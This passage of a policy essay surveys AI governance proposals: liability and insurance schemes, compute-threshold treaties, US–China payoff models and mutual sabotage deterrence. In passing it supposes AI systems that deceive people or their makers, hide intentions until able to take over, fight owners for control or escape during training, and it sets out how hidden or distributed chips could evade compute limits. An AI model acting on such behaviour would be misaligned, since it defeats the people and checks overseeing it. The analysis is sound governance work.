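Liability has a similar limit for smaller catastrophes. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that the company has no financial reason to limit the damage beyond that point.

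Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers whose AI systems cause smaller harms also pay for the catastrophes they risked. In Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking a risky drug. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the victims, so each receives another $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond compensation for the harm suffered.

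The $2 billion is the right amount only if the developer was certain to end up in court. If there was just a 10% chance that the system's faults would come to light in a case like this, the damages would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect on a developer's plans. Weil told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. The rarer near misses are, the larger the damages must be, and the more likely they are to bankrupt the developer, which is the problem his scheme was supposed to solve.

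Weil accepts that the approach works badly if near misses are unlikely. A system capable enough to take over might give no warning, or might hide its intentions until it could succeed. He thinks there would often be an earlier failure, perhaps because a system had narrow goals or tried to seize control too soon. Companies could be deterred without losing a case, as long as they expected to lose one if their system misbehaved.

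A developer might also learn to prevent the visible failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a reply to this objection under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil would set higher damages for the kinds of harm whose prevention also reduces the larger danger. Damages for deceiving trial participants, for example, would be higher if the methods that prevent it also stop a system from deceiving its makers. This would be difficult to judge in court, because researchers disagree about whether the methods do both, and the jury would have to choose between their testimonies.

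Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that leaves less to the jury. In his essay *Foom Liability*, named after a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very suddenly, the damages are

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose the fixed sum *M* and the multiplier *F*. *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
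- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole from other people

If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3, the developer would owe $180 million for the clinical trial with two signs present, agency and deception, and $131 billion for the same injuries with all eight. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. That criticism is fair, but under his own method a jury would have to distinguish a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, a difference that changes the damages tenfold. Hanson's formula is cruder but probably more predictable, which matters because a company can only respond to a penalty it can roughly foresee.

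Both argue for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. In an ordinary negligence case over a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Someone harmed by an AI system would similarly struggle to argue that the developer shouldn't have built it. They would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm, and often nobody knows of one.

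Weil thinks courts could extend strict liability to frontier AI without a radical change in the law, though he doesn't expect them to. Punitive damages are a bigger obstacle, because they normally require malice or recklessness and judges are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the victims' losses. In the clinical trial example, they would be 200 times those losses. He therefore looks to legislatures, which can change both rules by statute, subject to constitutional limits.

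Unlike a Pigouvian tax, liability doesn't require anyone to estimate each model's danger in advance, because a court sets the damages after seeing how the system failed. Liability also charges careful developers less than careless ones. But it applies to foreign developers only if courts in their countries enforce the judgment, which would probably require a treaty. It also doesn't cover indirect effects. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and one of them then neglects safety and causes a disaster, Weil sees no plausible way to hold the first company liable.

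### What compulsory insurance adds

Liability does little to deter a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could release it only after finding an insurer or investors willing to cover that harm. Even an optimistic developer would then have to convince someone with a financial reason to be cautious.

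Insurers would have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because extinction would never lead to a claim. They would care about that risk only indirectly, through the damages that Weil's or Hanson's proposal would impose for near misses. A rule that applies when a system is released would also come too late if the system escaped during training.

The market is far from offering such cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face, over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. A law that required more cover than anyone would sell would amount to a ban. A LessWrong post, also titled *Foom Liability*, describes this as a first reaction to Hanson's proposal, then settles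 on required cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious labs. Most of that range exceeds what Weil says insurers now offer.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, so his optimism deserves some scepticism, but one piece of evidence supports him. In the 1970s, with hardly any accidents to learn from, insurers estimated that a nuclear reactor would have a serious incident about once every 400 years of operation, while the government estimated once every 20,000 years. The insurers turned out to be much closer. However, engineers could analyse reactor accidents part by part. Trout and two founders of the same company acknowledge in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that nobody yet has sophisticated risk models for frontier AI.

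The largest companies could avoid outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Trout would prefer that the AI companies jointly own an insurer (a mutual), as nuclear operators do, so that each has a reason to check on the others. He suggests that if the companies won't set one up, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and create a joint pool to provide it.

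Insurance can also make people less willing to investigate their own mistakes. Trout describes cases after cyberattacks in which lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside experts from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. Weil's damages would give developers more reason to avoid investigating, since a developer that studied its own near miss might produce evidence against itself. Safety researchers especially need those studies. Compulsory incident reporting would help, because a company that has to disclose a failure anyway gains less by not looking into it.

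### The law at the end of 2026

No American law makes it illegal to train a dangerously capable model, so a bounty hunter would have no offence to prove. Ordinary whistleblower laws have the same gap because they protect only people who report violations of the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the dangers that worried the OpenAI and DeepMind employees weren't illegal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover some of these dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to deal properly with a specific danger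 to the public. A bounty would instead pay whistleblowers enough to make up for losing their jobs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already protects whistleblowers and makes large developers report their safeguards to the state. An earlier Californian bill would also have clarified who is liable for certain catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it.

State courts and legislatures mostly decide liability for AI harm, and the federal government has been trying to limit what states can do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The draft bill with fines of $1 million a day would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Weil wants any federal law of this kind to explicitly preserve the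 right to sue, because judges may otherwise conclude that the new rules have replaced that right.

Congress may now be more receptive. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The next month Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the party's plans for AI were still unclear and that some incoming committee leaders were trying to protect their own jurisdictions by lobbying against a special AI panel.

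## What would a political limit on AI development need in order to work?

A political limit forbids dangerous AI development, whereas a tax or a fine makes it more expensive. To work, a limit needs a definition of the forbidden activity, a measurable trigger, a way to detect violations, penalties, and a rule for lifting the limit. Of the main proposals under debate in 2026, only MIRI's has all five.

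### Who would have to stop, and for how long

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is MIRI's draft of a treaty that would put such a ban into practice. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop large training runs and some AI research everywhere, potentially for decades.

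Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two bills. One, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would ban new AI computing capacity in the United States and related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*, a campaign page for the bill, calls for a pause until people know more about the data centres. His bill with Representative Greg Casar goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

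Proposals from inside the industry are milder. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, thousands of AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodei uses the same phrase for his own plan, which starts with outside evaluators in every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

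| Proposal | What it prohibits | Whom it binds | When it ends | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of 2025 | Superintelligence | Everyone | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No international ban exists |
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and some research | All countries, if the coalition can enforce it | When alignment research has a long record of success, among other conditions | Draft |
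| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | New AI data centres and related exports | Companies in the United States | When people know more, in the campaigners' words | Not passed |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time the most advanced AI | Developers in the United States | Ban: never. Pause: when federal rules exist | Not passed |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody | No date | Open letter |
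| Amodei's plan | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | Anthropic first, then other companies and states | No date | Anthropic has committed to the first step |

The data centre bill restricts buildings, which are easy to see, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful model on chips that are already running. Amodei wants to limit the speed of AI progress, which is much harder to measure.

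### Why compute is the usual trigger

The bill from Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes what people fear reasonably well, but a developer could confirm that a system meets the definition only after building it. A court would also have to decide what "exceeds" means for a model that is better than people at mathematics but worse at running a shop. A practical limit therefore needs to depend on something inspectors can measure before training is finished.

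Proposed limits usually apply to compute, because developers have to plan it in advance and it requires expensive, specialized chips. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could legally repeat that run, but people could still use the finished model. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for training and running AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

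An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. At half that speed, 16 of them would need two weeks for a run of 10^22 FLOP and four years for one of 10^24. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore easily evade the lower threshold, but evading the upper one would take years.

Better algorithms shorten that project. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to match a given run falls threefold each year, which is close to Carlsmith's figure. If that rate continued, the same 16 chips would soon be enough to match a run that is illegal today.

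| Years of further algorithmic progress | FLOP needed to match a 10^24 run today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress in one step. MIRI's treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well. This restriction is the treaty's most intrusive part, and Scher and colleagues aren't happy about it, but the table suggests that a compute limit would work for only a few years without it.

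Distributed training, in which a developer splits one run across many sites, weakens detection more than it weakens the threshold itself. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks if data moved between them instantly. In practice the run would take longer, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data over slow internet connections. But no single site would break the 16-chip rule or use a suspicious amount of electricity.

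A limit on training also does not cover improvements that come from letting a finished model work longer on each problem. If such a model were already dangerous, or could do AI research by itself, governments would have to control how people used it too. That would affect far more people than a limit on training.

### What inspectors could check

| Method | What it can reveal | Does it exist now? |
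|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Yes |
| Chip sales and supply records | Where new chips go | Partly, but they miss many existing chips |
| Inspectors on site | What chips and staff are doing | Companies could admit them now, but no treaty requires it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research | Yes, with no guarantee that anyone talks |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring on chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Still in development |

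Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that a ban would be enforceable because so few companies make the equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The Federation of American Scientists has used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but satellites can't show what the chips inside are calculating.

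A political limit on AI development needs inspectors inside AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside employees, question them and examine the hardware, as inspectors already do at nuclear power plants and banks. AI agents could also search the companies' data for suspicious activity. The article claims that unapproved training would then be extremely difficult to hide, which is plausible for a known data centre but much less so for undeclared chips.

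Scher and colleagues argue that a voluntary register of chips wouldn't satisfy China or the United States, because each would assume the other was hiding some. They want intelligence agencies and police to search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. To check compliance with the research ban, officials would interview the people with the necessary skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

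Compliance is easiest to verify for a limit near today's frontier, because reaching it takes a huge building and thousands of chips. The low threshold MIRI prefers is the hardest to verify, because a developer could cross it in less than a month with about a thousand hidden chips. But a higher threshold would leave less margin if the dangerous level of capability turned out to be lower than expected.

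These methods could also help an authoritarian government track researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues admit this but argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That comparison is fair only if someone would otherwise build an aligned superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues expect alignment to fail, in which case nobody would control the system.

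### Penalties and the end of a limit

Within a country, the threat of prison can deter people whom fines would not, such as an engineer whose employer could pay any fine. The bill from Sanders and Casar would allow up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Between countries, MIRI's treaty starts with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and allows stronger measures, including sabotage, if those fail.

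Deciding when to lift a limit is also difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions could end once alignment research has a track record of several years, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. A council would govern their proposed treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Deciding whether the conditions have been met would require judgement, and a government that suspected its rival of cheating might leave the treaty long before then.

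The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has a clearer end, because it lasts until the new department issues its rules. But the end date would depend on how fast officials write those rules, and a department that wanted to please the industry could write weak ones quickly.

Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes in advance would also suit governments that disagree about when to use them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the laws, institutions and technology this requires an "Off Switch". Governments that don't expect superintelligence to kill anyone could still want one to guard against terrorism or a sudden military imbalance. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter calls for something similar. But an off switch doesn't reduce the risk until somebody uses it, and governments would still have to argue about when to use it, with more money at stake by then.

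### The dilemma between the United States and China

A country that stops AI development has to consider what its rival will do. The prisoner's dilemma that Basu sees between companies can also arise between countries. Suppose that a world without superintelligence is worth 60 to each country, owning the only superintelligence is worth 100, and living under the rival's is worth 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 55 on average. The American payoff comes first:

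| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 100 |
| **United States races** | 100, 10 | 55, 55 |

Racing gives the United States a payoff of 100 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 55 instead of 10 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 55, when each would have got 60 if both had held back. Fear of coming second makes this worse. Lawfare describes a race whose loser could face annihilation in a war with an opponent with unassailable military power.

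Now suppose both governments believe that superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and that extinction is worth 0. Every payoff that involves building it falls by half:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 60, 60 | 5, 50 |
| **United States races** | 50, 5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

A country that breaks a mutual halt now gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get by keeping to the halt, so neither side wants to break it. With these numbers, mutual restraint is stable whenever both governments put the chance of extinction above 40%. But racing together is also stable, because a country whose rival is racing gets 27.5 by racing too and only 5 by halting. Restraint, which was never the better choice before, is now better for a country that can trust its rival to halt as well.

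The more likely a government thinks extinction is, the less it needs to trust its rival to hold back. For a government that puts the chance of extinction at 50%, holding back makes sense only if the rival is at least 69% likely to do the same. At 75%, the required likelihood falls to 24%, and at 95% to about 4%. Verification therefore matters most when governments are worried about extinction but not convinced it will happen.

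This is roughly the main disagreement between supporters and critics of a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people who expect a country to cheat are imagining a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction. In the model, a government that believed this would cheat, because racing alone would be worth 95. The page argues that superintelligence would simply be suicide, and that leaders who understood this would want the treaty enforced because they would fear for their own lives.

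The belief has to be shared, however. If the United States put the risk at 50% and China at 5%, China would still gain 35 by breaking the halt. Somebody would have to convince its leaders that the risk is higher, or threaten them with an expected penalty greater than 35. The book's website relies partly on such threats, arguing that even a sceptical leader would hesitate to defy a coalition of major powers that had promised to defend themselves, by military force if necessary.

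In the model, each country is one person who chooses once. Real governments could slow down in small steps and stop cooperating if the other side cheated, which usually makes cooperation easier. This works less well if a single hidden project could decide the outcome before anyone could respond.

### What happens if one country slows alone?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

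Even if the leader slows gradually, it can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, unless its rivals slow down as well. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies continued at the old one, a six-month lead would disappear after a year. American companies would have made six months of progress in that year, so the frontier would be six months behind schedule. If they slowed to three-quarters of the old pace, the lead would disappear after two years, and the frontier would again be six months behind schedule.

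The United States might be able to slow AI progress on its own. *America First* considers this possibility on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers depend on American chips or learn from American models, slowing American development would slow them too. But nobody knows how large this effect would be. A country six months behind could presumably build today's frontier model in six months, even if it needed much longer to go further without a leader to follow.

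Critics add that less careful developers would take the lead. The Free Beacon article calls a one-sided American pause "unilateral disarmament" and argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under constant attack. The cybersecurity objection is weaker against a treaty like MIRI's, which restricts new training but lets people keep existing models, though it becomes stronger if attackers elsewhere get better models during the pause.

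Chinese developers may not be less careful, either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models. It also finds that the rules didn't dramatically slow innovation. China has more experience regulating AI than the United States does, but that doesn't show it would accept rules that hurt its industry.

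Leakage can happen within a country too. New York has a one-year moratorium on data centres, which companies can avoid by building in another state. A national ban, like the one in the data centre bill, would prevent that, but companies could still build abroad. President Trump opposes such a ban, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He wants them built in the US, but the same rule would also make a domestic limit harder to avoid.

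### Does the nuclear treaty show that a ban can work?

Supporters of an international limit often compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from building them.

The Free Beacon article argues that the treaty failed, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since then. It mostly credits American power for other countries' restraint, though North Korea and Pakistan built weapons anyway. Allies such as South Korea and Japan didn't build them because they trusted the United States to defend them, and politicians there are reconsidering now that they trust it less.

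The record is better than that count suggests. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and only North Korea joined and then left to build a bomb. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Dozens of countries with the money and skill to build a bomb have not done so. The critics may still be right that alliances explain much of this, because nobody can test what would have happened without alliances. Miotti points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is better evidence for deterrence between nuclear powers than for the treaty, which was meant to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

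A more serious difficulty is that a ban on superintelligence would have to meet a much higher standard than the NPT. The world has survived with nine nuclear states instead of five, but if one superintelligence could kill everyone, the ban could not fail even once. It would also require the strongest countries to give up the most, whereas the NPT let them keep their weapons.

On the other hand, a state can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and they make it safer from invasion. A superintelligence that its owner couldn't control would offer no such protection. This makes a ban on superintelligence easier to sustain than the NPT, provided governments believe they couldn't control one.

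### Would voters and governments accept a limit?

Most Americans want slower AI development. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's plan than to MIRI's.

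*2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, in The Nation, reports that 71% of Americans oppose building data centres. Even among Republicans, 55% opposed new ones in their own communities, according to a September poll cited in *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

Much of this opposition has little to do with extinction. People complain about electricity bills, water, pollution and noise, and a developer could deal with some of these complaints without slowing down. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a bill that Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced with a Democratic colleague to make data centres supply their own power. If it passed, residents would be better protected from rising electricity costs, and training could continue as before. A coalition of residents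 and people who fear superintelligence may be large enough to win a vote, but it could break up once the residents' complaints are resolved.

Hawley called for a moratorium on data centres after the Republicans' defeat in November. UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the new Democratic majority to begin by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. The bills from Sanders and his colleagues lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes them, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

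The US and Chinese governments have moved closer on safety without agreeing to slow down. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would include a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

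Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi also wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

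Bessent said the military agreement wouldn't affect the competition. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His position is much closer to the first payoff table than the second. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on how capable AI may become.

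## Can states deter one another from building superintelligence?

A government that doesn't trust its rival to keep a treaty can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat gives any state close to building superintelligence a reason to hold back. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

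### Why a state might threaten sabotage

The argument starts with states' fear that a rival could dominate them. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might learn to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM in AI Frontiers, say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Such a promise is hard to make binding, because a state that could defeat everyone would face no penalty for breaking it.

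The fear depends on the gap between two countries' systems. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching a threshold a week earlier wouldn't make a country supreme. Hendrycks and Khoja think the gap could widen quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months might then become overwhelming. The developer might also lose control of the resulting system, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.

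Under the proposed escalation ladder, rivals could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other government a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects easy targets at present, because the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily and most laboratories have lax security.

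A leading state that faces these threats can race on and risk war, or negotiate. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, sets out a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China makes the threats. The United States prefers a negotiated slowdown because a war would do so much harm. China has to slow down too, since sabotaging American projects while speeding up its own would probably provoke the war that both want to avoid.

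### A description and a recommendation

Advocates of MAIM argue that states are already in this position, because they have both the means and the motive to sabotage a rival. They recommend that governments make the situation more stable by telling each other what they couldn't tolerate, agreeing on an escalation ladder, building data centres away from cities and opening them to inspection. They also advise against fortifying projects so heavily that a rival would expect a bid for dominance.

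Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts numbers on the descriptive claim:

- China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: 70%.
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his definitions, the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% seems to be the chance that the delay also ends in American restraint. The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs, falling to 15% if each step's probability is ten percentage points lower.

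Someone can accept MAIM as a description of the strategic situation without accepting it as a policy. Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative in which the United States protects its data centres, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible.

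Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects. Rivals could then see what the projects were doing and would have less need for missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which requires protecting the model files. It is hard to see how a company could let Chinese intelligence in while keeping everyone else out.

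### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The main differences are these:

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
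|---|---|---|
| Can a rival see the forbidden act? | Yes, missile launches are easy to detect | It can see large data centres, but not easily what the AI can do |
| Is the red line clear? | Yes, the launch of a weapon | No, progress towards automated research is gradual |
| Will the response work? | Almost certainly | Sabotage may fail, or only delay the project |
| Can the victim respond after a first strike? | Yes, enough weapons survive | Perhaps not, once the rival has superintelligence |
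| Is there time to react? | Minutes, which is enough to launch | Perhaps only days or weeks, say critics; months or years, say defenders |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference between the two kinds of first strike mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

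Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from the attack itself. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must exceed 122 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, and 9,100 when it has a 10% chance. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make it safe for both sides to wait.

Waiting is much less safe in a race to superintelligence. If the winner controls its system, the loser can no longer punish the winner, and if the winner loses control, the disaster also reaches states that stayed out of the race. Each side therefore has a reason to move first, and deterrence by retaliation fails.

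Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation. A rival acts before the superintelligence exists, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The rival doesn't have to be identifiable either, since a developer who expects sabotage has the same reason for caution whoever carries it out. This answers two of the seven points well, but it makes the problem of recognising the danger more serious, because a state that acts first has to judge what its rival is about to do and can't wait for proof of an attack, as a retaliating state can.

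Nuclear weapons also complicate MAIM directly. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney think this threat could deter China from attacking American AI projects. Delaney separately doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would leave China with less to fear. MAIM therefore requires a government to believe both that a rival's superintelligence would defeat the government's nuclear deterrent and that the rival's own deterrent won't protect a data centre today.

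### Could a rival tell when to act?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's defenders underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. According to MIRI, this is hard partly because even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they often improve it considerably after training. MIRI also argues that a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too, so there may be no separate forbidden project to look for.

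MIRI also considers the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they don't know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but MIRI thinks governments would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research by a very large number of AI systems is a usable red line. They say that in most projections, superintelligence would follow months or years later. They add that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they would use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold.

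The example is of limited use for AI because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas research becomes automated gradually. A foreign government would struggle to tell when AI had gone from helping with research to doing it autonomously. A developer could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

Even a visible red line deters governments only if they take it seriously. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz argues that each state must believe that its rival fears superintelligence, would attack to prevent it, and would either succeed or start a total war. He cites North Korea as a warning because it bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it from building a bomb. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that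 language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might react too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect both countries' security services to understand the danger. These services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. But a leader who receives a plan of attack must still decide whether an uncertain forecast about AI justifies risking war.

### Is a delay enough to deter anyone?

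Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that has long worked on nuclear strategy, object that the threatened penalty is essentially the same as what the rival would lose by obeying, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument. The rival loses its project whether sabotage succeeds or it gives the project up voluntarily.

The payoff tables for the United States and China show how much this matters. In one case, China put the risk of extinction at 5% and stood to gain 35 by breaking a mutual halt. Suppose it loses *L* if the United States sabotages the attempt, and otherwise ends up where it started. Breaking the halt stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds

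35 / (35 + *L*)

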